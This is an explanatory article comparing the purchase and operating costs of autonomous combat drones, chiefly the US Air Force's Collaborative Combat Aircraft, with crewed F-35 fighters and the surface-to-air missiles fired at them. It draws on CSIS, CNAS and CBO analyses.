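# Comparing the Cost of Autonomous Drones with Crewed Fighters and Surface-to-Air Missiles

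## The comparison and the terms it uses

Military planners increasingly compare autonomous combat drones with crewed fighters on cost. An autonomous combat drone has no pilot on board, and its software flies most of the mission under a human's orders. A crewed fighter is a combat jet with a pilot in the cockpit, such as the American F-35 or F-15E. An air force with a fixed budget can buy a few fighters or many drones, and its planners have to judge which force would do more in a war. In the U.S. Air Force's *CCA Background Briefing Transcript*, an official asks how to get more aircraft into an air campaign at a reasonable price, and part of the answer is "affordable mass".

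TWZ's *CCA Loyal Wingmen Drones To Cost Quarter To Third Of An F-35* put the average cost of an F-35 with its engine at about $82.5 million in 2023, so a billion dollars bought twelve. At a quarter of that price, the low end of what the Air Force then expected to pay for its new drones, a billion dollars would buy 48. But a planner also needs to know what each aircraft costs to keep in service, how many flights it makes before an enemy shoots it down, and what it accomplishes on each flight.

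The question has become pressing because fighters keep getting more expensive. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, write in *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* that the unit cost of a new generation of fighter has risen more than tenfold every 20 years on average since the Wright brothers. By 2022 the US Air Force fleet was less than half its 1990 size.

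### The cost-exchange ratio

Analysts also compare the drone with the missile that a defender fires at it. They usually use the cost-exchange ratio, which divides what one side spends or loses in an engagement by what the other side spends or loses. The ratio can't be interpreted without knowing which side's costs are in the numerator.

Wes Rumbaugh's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, published by CSIS, discusses a much-reported case in which a US Navy ship in the Red Sea fires a $2 million Standard Missile-2 at a $2,000 drone launched by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is 1,000, or 2,000 if the ship fires two missiles to be sure of a hit. If one missile instead brings down a $20 million jet drone, the ratio falls to 0.1, because the drone cost ten times as much as the missile.

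Defenders do tend to start at a disadvantage. Rumbaugh found that American defensive missiles cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones in the 2024 budget, mainly because hitting a missile in flight takes exceptional speed, range and guidance. (Rumbaugh still thinks the ratio misleading, since it omits the value of whatever the interceptor protects, and Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* carries a similar warning.)

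The idea is older than cheap drones. The Defense Department's study of nuclear defence, *Damage Limiting* (1964), compared the cost of American defences with the cost of the Soviet attacks they would have to meet. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, made the comparison a rule in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. He said a new missile defence had to be effective, survivable and "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defence had to be cheap enough that the other side had no incentive to add more missiles.

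Nitze's words "at the margin" mean that he was comparing the next increment of defence with the next increment of offence, including any countermeasures. Most ratios in the press just divide one price by another. In 1986 Nitze added that the test was also valid for other military systems. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, traces this history and objects to rejecting a defence solely because it fails the test.

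### The aircraft and the missiles

The F-35 is the usual benchmark for crewed fighters. Its closest autonomous counterpart is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet-powered drone that the US Air Force is developing to fly with crewed fighters, extend their reach and carry some of their weapons or sensors. A CCA can carry out orders in a complex mission without step-by-step instructions.

In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, the General Atomics FQ-42 and the Anduril FQ-44. The service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a goal of over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. In September the Air Force named the two aircraft (Stassis 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*) and raised its near-term target to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat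 Aircraft By 2032*). The programme is still in testing. In a live shot over the Mojave Desert, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target (Stassis 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The price is secret. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* would say only that it is at or below a third of an F-35's, or roughly less than $30 million.

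The MQ-9 Reaper is an older kind of drone. A crew flies it from the ground, and it stays up for many hours to watch and strike targets. It can still cost up to $50 million, depending on what it carries, and at least 45 have been lost since February 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *After ‘concerning’ losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster*.

A one-way attack drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed or the American LUCAS, flies into its target and destroys itself. LUCAS costs about $35,000. The role of such a drone is closer to a cruise missile's than a fighter's, and analysts usually treat it as a cruise missile when estimating its cost. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends roughly $350,000 per target struck with Shahed-type drones, compared with around $1 million with its most cost-effective missile.

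Defenders can fire surface-to-air missiles at any of these aircraft from the ground or from ships. These missiles are one kind of interceptor, which is any munition fired to destroy something in flight.

### Expendable, attritable and reusable

An expendable system is built to be used once. An ordinary reusable aircraft is one its owner always plans to get back. An "attritable" aircraft is also built to return and fly again, but it is cheap enough that its owner can accept losing it.

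The word "attritable" entered official Pentagon programme documents in 1999, in a test report on the Predator drone. Milonas, Knight and Hundman (2024), in *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, quote the reasoning that the air vehicle cost less than $3.5 million and that its loss over enemy territory would not give away sensitive technology. Both conditions mattered, so a cheap airframe with a secret sensor would not have qualified.

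Later attempts to set the boundaries differ from one another. The table shows two schemes that Milonas and colleagues describe, one from the Air Force and one from a proposal in Congress, and a third scheme from 2026.

| Scheme | Expendable | Attritable | Beyond attritable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force scale | One use; very low cost; loss assured | 1 to 100 uses; $2–20 million; tolerance of loss varies | Many uses; high cost; very low tolerance of loss |
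| Congressional proposal for CCAs | Up to $3 million; lost after its mission | Up to $10 million; may not return | Up to $25 million; loss not acceptable |
| Small Wars Journal scale | Levels 1–3, from one-time use to systems where speed of replacement dominates | Levels 4–6, loss tolerable on stated conditions | Level 7, irreplaceable national assets |

A $20 million CCA is at the top of the attritable range on the Air Force's scale, but the congressional caps put it in the "exquisite" category, for aircraft that nobody should plan to lose.

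Writers and officials use "attritable" even more loosely than they define it. Milonas and colleagues report the $2–20 million range as the Pentagon's definition, but a page later they call a small Army reconnaissance drone attritable, although its price starts at about $39,800. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, launched in 2023 to field thousands of "attritable autonomous" systems, included the Switchblade 600 in its first batch, although that munition destroys itself when it hits its target.

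In *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Giordano and John Bitterman of the National Defense University argue that people use "attritable" as shorthand for "fairly cheap", though no statute, regulation or formal policy defines it. They say that programmes are funded anyway, and that officials, programme managers and designers work to different expectations. Their own definition, published in July 2026, is a system designed to do its mission and return when possible, but whose loss is acceptable both operationally and economically because industry can replace it as fast as combat consumes it.

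The third part distinguishes their version from others, and it makes attritability depend on the factory as well as the aircraft. A force that uses up 10,000 one-way drones a month at $35,000 each needs $350 million a month for production alone, plus suppliers who can deliver the parts. By this standard, a $5 million drone with a three-year wait for its engine is not attritable.

### The case for the drone

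The standard argument has five premises.

1. The drone is cheaper to buy. Its designers need no life support, cockpit displays or escape system, and each aircraft can carry part of a fighter's equipment instead of all of it.
2. It is cheaper to own. Engineers can build it for a shorter life with less maintenance, and one operator can supervise several aircraft.
3. An air force can lose it without losing a crew. Commanders can therefore send it where the risk to a pilot would be too high.
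4. Reuse spreads its price over many sorties, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft on one mission. A $20 million drone that flies 20 sorties before its loss has cost $1 million in airframe for each. An expendable weapon costs its full price every time.
5. It makes the defender spend more than the attacker, because the missiles needed to stop it cost more than the drones they destroy.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, stated the first and third premises in 2023 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. He said that if the service bought only F-35s, their crewed successors and B-21 bombers, "you can't afford the Air Force". He also said that the new drones were "not expendables", but that the service could lose a fraction of them without much effect on operations.

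Goldston's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* draws a starker contrast on price, with a CCA at $25–30 million costing about a tenth of the original estimate for a crewed sixth-generation fighter. Allen and Goldston's earlier paper for CSIS also considers delivery time. A new F-35 arrives two to three years after it is ordered, which could be too late to replace losses in a war with China. Removing the pilot makes a low price possible but does not guarantee it. The same paper notes that the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, can cost $130 million or more, mostly because of its sensors and low production numbers.

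The Air Force initially planned a stealthy, high-end aircraft for the second batch of CCAs. It reconsidered after wargames in which large numbers of low-end drones proved more valuable in a Pacific war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*.

Analysts at CNAS do not all share the same view of drones. Paul Scharre told Congress that low-cost attritable platforms were a "paradigm-busting" concept inside the Pentagon. According to Milonas and colleagues, Stacie Pettyjohn broadly agrees with the view that drones are strategically ineffective.

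The fullest official statement of the argument came in July 2026 from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that seeks out commercial technology. Its notice, *Massed Modular Aircraft*, followed heavy Reaper losses in the war against Iran, as Breaking Defense's *DIU seeks cheaper drones to carry out Reaper missions* (2026) explained. DIU called reliance on aircraft above $30 million, crewed or uncrewed, "unsustainable" against layered air defences. Both the Reaper, at $50 million, and the F-35 exceed that figure. DIU asked industry for a drone with low total ownership cost, designed from the start with the expectation that some would be lost. It expected large groups of these drones to make an enemy use up expensive missiles faster than it could replace them.

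DIU claims that existing aircraft are in trouble partly because anti-aircraft weapons are becoming cheap, and that the new drones will win partly because anti-aircraft missiles are expensive. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if the defender has both cheap and expensive weapons and must use the expensive ones against the new drones. If the cheap ones are enough, the fifth premise fails.

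### Drone against fighter, drone against missile

The first four premises concern one side's budget and compare two aircraft that the same air force might buy for the same work. The fifth compares the budgets of two enemies. Many arguments for the drone treat these two comparisons as one, although they can lead to different conclusions.

This example compares a fighter at $82.5 million, a CCA at $20 million and a $2 million surface-to-air missile that, for simplicity, never misses. The CCA costs about a quarter as much as the fighter but ten times as much as the missile that destroys it. The fighter costs 41 times as much as the missile, so switching to drones improves the attacker's position considerably without reversing it. The defender would have to fire ten missiles for each drone destroyed before the two sides' costs were equal. With the $35,000 LUCAS, the attacker has the advantage,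 because the defender spends 57 times what the attacker loses. But LUCAS cannot escort a fighter, fire an air-to-air missile or return to base, so its cost advantage over the missile is no evidence that it could replace an F-35.

The case for the CCA against missiles depends more on numbers than on cost. At these prices, a billion dollars buys 12 fighters or 50 drones. At one missile each, shooting them all down costs the defender $24 million for the fighters or $100 million for the drones, a small fraction of the attacker's billion in either case. However, a defender with 40 missiles ready to fire could destroy all 12 fighters but would still face ten of the drones.

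## What the aircraft cost to buy

The $82.5 million price that most comparisons give for an F-35 has been out of date since September 2026, and it never included everything an air force pays to acquire the aircraft.

### One fighter, several prices

The $82.5 million is a flyaway cost, the price of producing one aircraft with its engine and radar but without development, spares or support. It applies to the F-35A, the Air Force version, in production lots 15 to 17. For lots 18 and 19, the programme office gave a figure of $92.0 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Each F-35 Variant Really Costs Right Now*. The F-35B, which can land vertically, has risen to $121.4 million and the carrier-based F-35C to $110.8 million. Breaking Defense's *F-35 costs jump in latest production lots* attributes the increases to inflation, more expensive raw materials and supply problems. The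 price had earlier been falling, and Lockheed Martin (2019) announced that the F-35A had dropped below $80 million.

Other published figures are easy to mistake for the flyaway cost. The airframe contract for lots 18 and 19 covers 296 aircraft for $24.3 billion, or about $82 million each. That is close to the old F-35A price, but it averages all three versions and excludes the engine. *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, adds the engine contracts and puts the average at about $104 million. The Pentagon's August 2026 acquisition report lists the F-35A at only $78 million because it uses 2012 dollars.

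The procurement unit cost is the flyaway cost plus the cost of what the service must buy with the aircraft, such as support equipment and training systems. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested $3.1 billion for 24 F-35As and $2.3 billion for 14 more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). That averages $142 million per aircraft, about 50 percent more than the flyaway cost.

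The Department of Defense's *FY2027 Weapons* (2026) lists $7.4 billion for the same 38 aircraft. That is $194 million each, more than twice the flyaway cost, because the total also includes spares and modifications to jets already in service. Hanscom Air Force Base's *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF* describes the $7.4 billion only as money to purchase 38 F-35s, which could lead readers to mistake $194 million for the flyaway cost.

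Development comes on top of all this. The usual measure that includes it is the programme acquisition unit cost:

programme acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + military construction) ÷ number of aircraft

The Pentagon now expects to spend $536.2 billion to acquire the F-35, including $106.6 billion for research, development and testing. The American services plan to buy 2,456 aircraft, so the average is $218 million per aircraft, including $43 million for development.

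| Measure | What it includes | Cost per F-35 |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe contract, lots 18–19 | Average of all versions, no engine | $82 million |
| Flyaway cost, lots 18–19 | One F-35A with engine and radar | $92 million |
| Procurement, fiscal 2027 | The Air Force's purchase request for 38 aircraft | $142 million |
| Procurement with upgrades, fiscal 2027 | The same, plus spares and modifications to existing jets | $194 million |
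| Programme acquisition unit cost | All versions, with development | $218 million |

These costs also depend on how fast the customer buys. FlightGlobal reported that estimates of the F-35A's flyaway, procurement and acquisition unit costs all rose when the Air Force cut its maximum purchase from 80 aircraft a year to 60 and extended the programme by six years.

A fair comparison therefore uses the same definition of cost for both aircraft. A CCA at $30 million costs about a third of an F-35A's flyaway cost but only a seventh of the $218 million figure. The second ratio is misleading because it includes development costs for the fighter but not for the drone. Older fighter designs are not cheap either. The F-15EX is an updated version of a jet that entered service in 1975, and the 2027 request includes $2.96 billion in procurement money for 24 of them, or $123 million each.

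### Augustine's law

The tenfold rise in fighter prices every 20 years is a finding of Norman Augustine, a Defense Department official who in 1979 charted their unit cost since 1910. If a fighter costs C today, the trend puts the cost of a new one t years later at

C × 10^(t/20)

This is growth of about 12 percent a year, or a doubling every six years. The defence budget grew far more slowly. Augustine extended both trends and joked that in 2054 "the entire defense budget will purchase just one aircraft", which the Air Force and Navy would have to share.

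*The Economist* found that the trend still held in 2010. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* extends it to the F-35, which cost an average of $140 million when it became operational in 2016, and to a crewed sixth-generation fighter, which then-Air Force Secretary Kendall estimated would cost about $300 million. The Air Force envisioned buying only 200 of the sixth-generation fighters at that price. The Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters of all types in fiscal 2025, 72 percent fewer than in 1985.

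Kendall's $300 million estimate is below Augustine's trend line. Growth at the old rate would have taken a $140 million fighter to $300 million by 2023, and would take it to about $700 million by 2030. Cost growth may have slowed, or the estimate may be too low. The sixth-generation fighter, now Boeing's F-47, is still in development, and the 2027 budget request includes $5.0 billion for that work and nothing for production. CSIS points out that Air Force fighters have often exceeded their cost estimates.

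CSIS gives its figures in nominal dollars, though it thinks adjusting for inflation would not change the overall picture much. The adjustment does make the increase noticeably smaller. If prices in general rise 3 percent a year, they rise 1.8-fold in 20 years, so a tenfold increase in nominal dollars over that period is about 5.5-fold in real terms, which is still far more than a defence budget can keep up with.

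The figures also exclude development and sustainment. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, put the F-35's sustainment cost at $1.58 trillion. CSIS's comparison of a $25–30 million CCA with a $300 million fighter therefore covers only production prices.

Drones may follow the same trend, because removing the pilot changes none of the causes that CSIS blames for it. These are mergers among contractors, contracts that reimburse whatever a company spends, and the way the Pentagon sets requirements. CSIS doubts that complexity explains the trend, because a 2009 study by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with practically no growth in cost.

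CSIS cites SpaceX as a hopeful precedent. The company developed its first two rockets for $400 million. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that developing the Falcon 9 alone would have cost nearly $4 billion under the agency's usual management, or $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. An official cost model can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten when a company works differently. But these are development costs for rockets, so they tell us little about the production price of a combat aircraft.

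### Why a drone is cheaper to build

Leaving out the pilot saves more than the price of the ejection seat and displays. A cockpit also needs a canopy, pressurisation, oxygen and cooling, and the airframe has to be large enough to hold them. A larger airframe needs more thrust and fuel, which add further weight. Without a cockpit, a drone can be much smaller and need less thrust and fuel.

An aircraft's size strongly affects the cost of its engine. The contracts for F-35 engines in lots 18 and 19 come to $6.6 billion, or about $22 million per aircraft, which is most of the target price of an entire CCA. A small drone can use a business-jet engine, as Anduril's FQ-44 does, and other customers have already paid for most of that engine's development.

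Design life matters too. The average Air Force fighter is about 27 years old, according to the Congressional Research Service, so its structure has to survive decades of training flights. If the owner expects to lose or retire a drone much sooner, engineers can use a lighter structure and do less fatigue testing. (The savings on training and upkeep are a separate matter from the purchase price.)

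Drones can also cost less because each does a narrower job. CSIS partly blames the F-35's cost on a "jack-of-all-trades" design, whereas a fleet of drones can divide the work among several simpler aircraft. An air force could in principle get some of this saving from specialisation with a simpler crewed fighter.

### Price per pound

Engineers often make a first estimate of an aircraft's price by multiplying its empty weight by a typical price per pound. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA Drones Could Cost Less Than $1,200 per Pound* reports that Robert Winkler, a vice president at the drone maker Kratos, applied this method to CCAs at a conference in September 2024. He put crewed fighters and surveillance aircraft at $4,000 to $6,000 a pound and "CCA-type equipment" at $1,200. Some companies were promising $600 to $800.

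These are round numbers from a company that sells such drones. The F-35A is a useful check on them. It weighs about 29,300 pounds empty and costs $92.0 million, or a little over $3,100 a pound, which is below Winkler's range for crewed aircraft. The drone costs 20 to 30 percent as much per pound as a crewed aircraft on Winkler's figures, and nearly 40 percent as much as the F-35A, so "about a third" is a reasonable summary.

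The method gives an implausible weight for the CCA. At $1,200 a pound, a $25 million aircraft would weigh nearly 21,000 pounds, more than an empty F-16, and both CCA designs are far lighter. Either the real price is well below $25 million, or $1,200 a pound is too low, or much of the money goes on things that the airframe's weight doesn't predict.

Winkler's remarks support the last explanation. Winkler said most of a CCA's cost would be its mission equipment, meaning radars, cameras and other sensors. The Air Force has superb sensors at very high prices, but it lacks a reusable one that fits a cheap airframe. A radar's price depends on its electronics and the range it has to reach, so mounting it on a lighter aircraft doesn't make it cheaper.

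Suppose a drone weighs 5,000 pounds and its airframe costs $1,200 a pound, or $6 million. Adding $10 million of sensors brings the total to $16 million, or $3,200 a pound, about the same cost per pound as the F-35A. Halving the airframe's cost would then reduce the total by less than a fifth. The Global Hawk's cost reached $130 million largely because of sensors too.

The Air Force limited the problem in its first batch by choosing a simple role. Major General Joseph Kunkel, who directed the service's force design, called the aircraft "a missile truck", meant to add to the few missiles that stealthy fighters can carry internally. Such a drone can carry fewer sensors of its own, though this limits what it can do alone.

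### What the Air Force is paying for the CCA

Kendall's target price for a CCA was $25–30 million, about a third of the price of an F-35. Officials say they have met it. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said at a webinar in March 2026, "Not only have we met it, we are doing much better than that" (DefenseScoop, *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027*, 2026).

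When the Air Force awarded the production contracts in June, Helfrich said only that the programme was meeting its target. Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, inferred a price under $30 million, using the old F-35A price of $82.5 million as the base. The Air Force declined to say how many aircraft each company will build in the first of the three production lots.

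The CCA's price target is a fraction of the F-35's price, so it rises when the F-35 becomes more expensive. The F-35's latest increase, from $82.5 million to $92.0 million, raised a one-third target from $27.5 million to $30.7 million. The CCA could therefore cost about $3 million more and still meet the target.

The price per aircraft can't be calculated from the fiscal 2027 budget request because the Department of Defense's table leaves the quantity column blank. *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the request at $996.5 million, plus $150 million in advance payments for the 2028 purchase. The Department of Defense combines these into $1,147.9 million for procurement and adds $1,431.0 million for research and development, for a total of about $2.6 billion.

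Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, estimated that the budget would buy about 30 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested around 40 if the price drops below $25 million. Both estimates start from an assumed price, so dividing the budget by either one only returns that price. Even an official quantity would not be enough to calculate the flyaway cost, because the procurement money includes initial spares.

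Sharp also expects the early aircraft to cost more than later ones, because workers and suppliers become more efficient with practice. Cost analysts describe this with a learning curve, in which the unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. If the CCA's cost fell 10 percent with each doubling, the 480th aircraft would cost about a third less than the 30th. The F-35's price fell for years and then rose again, so the CCA may not see steady savings.

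Fleet size matters even more once development is included. The Air Force had spent almost $1.91 billion on developing CCAs since fiscal 2024, and the 2027 request would bring the total to about $3.3 billion. That adds $22 million to the cost of each aircraft in a fleet of 150, or $7 million in the fleet of 500 that the service now wants by 2032. A $30 million CCA would then cost $52 million or $37 million. An F-35A with its share of development costs $135 million, which is 2.6 times as much as a CCA in the smaller fleet and 3.7 times as much as one in the larger fleet.

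These ratios are rough. They include some CCA money for later designs, which overstates the cost of the first ones, and leave out development after 2027, which understates it. But they still show that the drone's cost advantage depends on the Air Force buying it in large numbers.

For now, the Air Force plans to buy both aircraft. It asked for 38 F-35As in fiscal 2027, up from 24 the year before, along with its first production CCAs. According to the Congressional Research Service, it wants 1,558 crewed fighters by 2035, not counting CCAs, and describes the drones as an addition to those fighters. Under this plan, CCAs would add to total spending even though each costs less than an F-35.

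### From $3 million to $30 million

The strongest evidence against the drone being cheap is the price history of its predecessors. The Air Force Research Laboratory's low-cost attritable aircraft programme, a direct predecessor of the CCA, set out to build a drone for $3 million. CSIS points out that the projected price of a "low-cost" autonomous fighter then rose roughly tenfold in eight years. The fighters Augustine studied took 20 years to rise by as much. The drone's price therefore grew by at least 30 percent a year, compared with 12 percent for the fighters.

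The comparison is slightly unfair to the CCA. The $3 million was a goal for a research programme, and nobody had to deliver a combat fleet at that price. The CCA has to carry air-to-air missiles and fight up to 700 nautical miles from its base. Two prices, one of them only a goal, are also too few to show a trend.

Fighters became expensive because capabilities kept being added to them. Each extra requirement may be sensible on its own, but together they can defeat the purpose of the aircraft. CSIS worries that the Pentagon will again pursue performance regardless of cost and spread the work across the country to please Congress. At $25–30 million, the CCA already costs more than the $20 million upper end of the Air Force's own range for attritable aircraft.

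Officials at first expected later batches to be more sophisticated and more expensive. DefenseScoop reports that since 2025 they have leaned towards cheaper designs that they could more easily afford to lose. Nine companies hold early development contracts for the second batch.

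## What they cost to own and operate

According to official estimates, the United States will spend about three times as much on keeping its F-35s in service as on acquiring them. Running costs can therefore outweigh a large difference in purchase price.

Analysts divide an aircraft's life-cycle cost into four parts:

life-cycle cost = development + procurement + operation and support + disposal

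Acquisition costs are mainly development and procurement. Operation and support costs cover people, fuel, spare parts and repairs for as long as the aircraft serve, and disposal adds a small cost at the end. Removing the pilot affects operation and support costs most, because it changes how much an air force has to fly in peacetime.

### Why crewed aircraft fly so much

Pilots lose their skills without regular practice, so air forces fly their fighters constantly even in peacetime. The burden is heaviest for the Navy. *To Save Money, Go Unmanned* (Scharre and Burg, 2014) points out that Navy pilots spend much of their flying time learning to land on a moving ship and then keeping up that skill. An automated aircraft lands itself, and its software performs as well after a year in a hangar as before.

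Someone still has to command the drone, but that person can do most of the training in a simulator. An early example is the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that its pilot directs with a keyboard and mouse. Scharre and Burg report that learning to control it takes 75 percent fewer flying hours than learning to fly the E-8 JSTARS, a large crewed surveillance aircraft. Before that training, crewed-aircraft trainees fly more than 100 hours and drone trainees fewer than 40. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* cites an estimate that the Air Force's full training course for drone pilots costs 95 percent less per pilot than the traditional one.

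These figures come from surveillance drones, which mostly fly long, steady patrols. Commanding a drone in air combat may take more practice. But whatever the mission, an air force that flies less buys less fuel, wears out fewer parts, has fewer crashes and needs fewer aircraft for training.

### The CNAS model

CNAS's *The $100 Billion Question* (2015) uses a cost model to compare crewed and uncrewed versions of a future carrier-based fighter that would replace the Navy's F/A-18E/F.

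The crewed fleet starts with ten air wings, the groups of aircraft that fly from carriers. Each has 24 of the new fighters, which makes 240. CNAS then adds three groups of aircraft:

- Training aircraft equal 37 percent of the 240, or 89.
- Aircraft in depot maintenance, meaning major overhaul, equal 15 percent of the first two groups together, or 49.
- Attrition aircraft replace those that crash. At three losses per 100,000 flying hours, the Navy needs 85 of them over 25 years.

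The last number depends on how much everyone flies. Aircraft in the air wings fly 31 hours a month each and training aircraft fly 23, so the total over 25 years is

(240 × 31 + 89 × 23) × 12 × 25 ≈ 2.85 million hours

At three losses per 100,000 hours, there would then be 85 crashes, and the whole fleet comes to 463 aircraft. Even if the Navy sent out six carriers at once, the most it plans for, only 144 of these aircraft, fewer than a third, would be at sea.

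CNAS priced this fleet using the F-35C's expected costs at the time, $130 million per aircraft and $29,000 per flying hour. Buying the fleet would cost $60.2 billion and operating it $84.9 billion. CNAS gives the total as $141.5 billion, but the two parts add up to $145.1 billion, a difference too small to affect the argument.

The conservative uncrewed case changes only the training squadron, which shrinks from 89 aircraft to 16. Deck handlers and mechanics still need real aircraft to practise on, and squadrons need some for exercises with crewed jets. Under the same formulas, the number of aircraft in depot maintenance falls to 38 and the number of crashes to 70, for a fleet of 364. The Navy saves $12.9 billion by buying 99 fewer aircraft and $14.6 billion by flying about 500,000 fewer hours. The total saving of $27.5 billion is close to CNAS's minimum estimate of about $30 billion.

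CNAS thought a saving of more than $100 billion was more likely. Most of the additional saving would come from the Navy buying six air wings instead of ten. A crewed air wing needs its jets between deployments so that its pilots can practise, but drone operators can use simulators while their aircraft go to sea on another ship. The National Interest's *US Military Could Save Billions of Dollars By Doing This One Thing* (2016) gives the savings for all three of CNAS's cases.

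| CNAS case | Saving | Share of the crewed fleet's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30–54 billion | 21 percent |
| Moderate | $80–140 billion | 55–57 percent |
| Aggressive | $95–170 billion | 67 percent |

The last column gives the low end of each range as a share of the cost of the $141.5 billion fleet, and the high end as a share of the cost of a fleet of fighters at $220 million each, the highest price CNAS considered. The fighter's price changes the saving in dollars but hardly changes the percentage.

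Under the same formulas, a Navy with six air wings, 16 training aircraft and unchanged monthly flying hours needs 227 aircraft and saves about $71 billion, or half the cost. That agrees with the 40 to 50 percent that Scharre and Burg estimated a year earlier. Saving two thirds would also require the remaining aircraft to fly less.

### Equal price and equal capability

CNAS calls the model a "think piece" with many simplifying assumptions. Scharre worked on both the model and the 2014 article. His co-author on the article, Daniel Burg, had been a strategy manager for Northrop Grumman's naval combat drone.

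CNAS assumes that the drone costs as much to build as the fighter. Scharre told the National Interest that cockpit costs were negligible, because speed, range, stealth and weapons determine a combat aircraft's price. Companies that sell small drones would disagree, but the assumption makes CNAS's estimate of the savings more credible, because the Navy saves more if the drone is also cheaper to build.

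CNAS is less cautious about development costs, which it leaves out on the grounds that two aircraft with the same mission cost about the same to develop. But a combat drone needs autonomy software that a crewed fighter doesn't. If that software cost $30 billion more to develop than the cockpit and its systems, it would cancel the entire saving in the conservative estimate.

CNAS's most doubtful assumption is that autonomy and communications have matured enough to make the drone at least as good as the crewed fighter. If the Navy instead needed more drones than fighters to do the same work, and costs rose in proportion to fleet size, the conservative saving would disappear at 27 percent more drones than fighters, and the aggressive saving at three times as many drones as fighters.

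The cases with the largest savings also leave the Navy with the fewest aircraft to replace combat losses. CNAS bases the 85 attrition aircraft on the F/A-18's accident rate from 1990 to 2013 and includes none for combat losses. In a war, the Navy could replace jets that were shot down with jets from the training squadron and the air wings at home. A fleet of 227 drones has far fewer to spare, so part of the saving comes from giving up a wartime reserve.

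Scharre didn't expect the Navy to replace all its crewed fighters, and thought a mix would be better. A mixed force would save less, partly because the crewed jets would still need their own training squadrons.

### The Global Hawk and the P-8

The Congressional Budget Office's 2021 report *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared the Air Force's uncrewed RQ-4 Global Hawk with the Navy's crewed P-8 patrol aircraft. Per flying hour, the RQ-4's recurring costs, such as fuel, maintenance and personnel, were 38 percent lower, but its life-cycle costs were only 17 percent lower.

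The result looks odd at first, because the RQ-4 also costs less to buy and flies more hours each year. The explanation is in how CBO spreads the purchase price:

life-cycle cost per hour = recurring cost per hour + acquisition cost ÷ lifetime flying hours

The first four rows below are CBO's figures, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft*. The last three follow from them.

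| | RQ-4 (uncrewed) | P-8 (crewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million |
| Flying hours per year | 945 | 589 |
| Recurring cost per hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Life-cycle cost per hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |
| Acquisition cost per hour | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| Implied lifetime hours | 14,500 | 24,800 |
| Implied years of service | 15 | 42 |

The RQ-4 flies 60 percent more each year, but the P-8 lasts almost three times as long. The purchase price therefore adds $4,100 more to the cost of each flight hour for the RQ-4 than for the P-8, which offsets more than a third of the RQ-4's $11,200 hourly saving in recurring cost. If the RQ-4 flew 24,800 hours in its lifetime, as the P-8 does, it would cost about $28,300 an hour, 33 percent less than the P-8.

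Accidents are one reason for the shorter life. The Air Force lost RQ-4s at a rate of 23 per million flying hours between 1994 and 2019, while the Navy had not lost any P-8s. At that rate, an RQ-4 has more than a one-in-four chance of being destroyed before it reaches 14,500 hours. The RQ-4's loss rate is lower than the 30 per million that CNAS assumed for its naval drone, although the RQ-4 doesn't land on ships.

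The two aircraft aren't substitutes, since the P-8 carries far more equipment. Much of the P-8's cost data also came from projections or from its first years of service, when maintenance is usually cheaper. Acquisition Talk suggests this makes the P-8 look cheaper than it will turn out to be.

CBO's measure also suits patrol aircraft better than fighters. A patrol aircraft does its job by flying, so cost per flying hour is a reasonable way to value it. A fighter's peacetime job is to be ready for war, and if a drone can stay ready in a hangar, flying it less saves money even though the cost per hour rises. A $30 million CCA that flies 24 hours a year for ten years costs $125,000 per flying hour in purchase price alone, but that figure can't be used to judge whether it was a good buy.

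CBO's arithmetic shows the importance of service life. An F-35A that costs $92 million and serves for 30 years costs $3.1 million a year to buy, while a $30 million CCA that lasts ten years costs $3 million a year. Per year of service, the drone is barely cheaper to buy in peacetime, so any large saving has to come from running costs.

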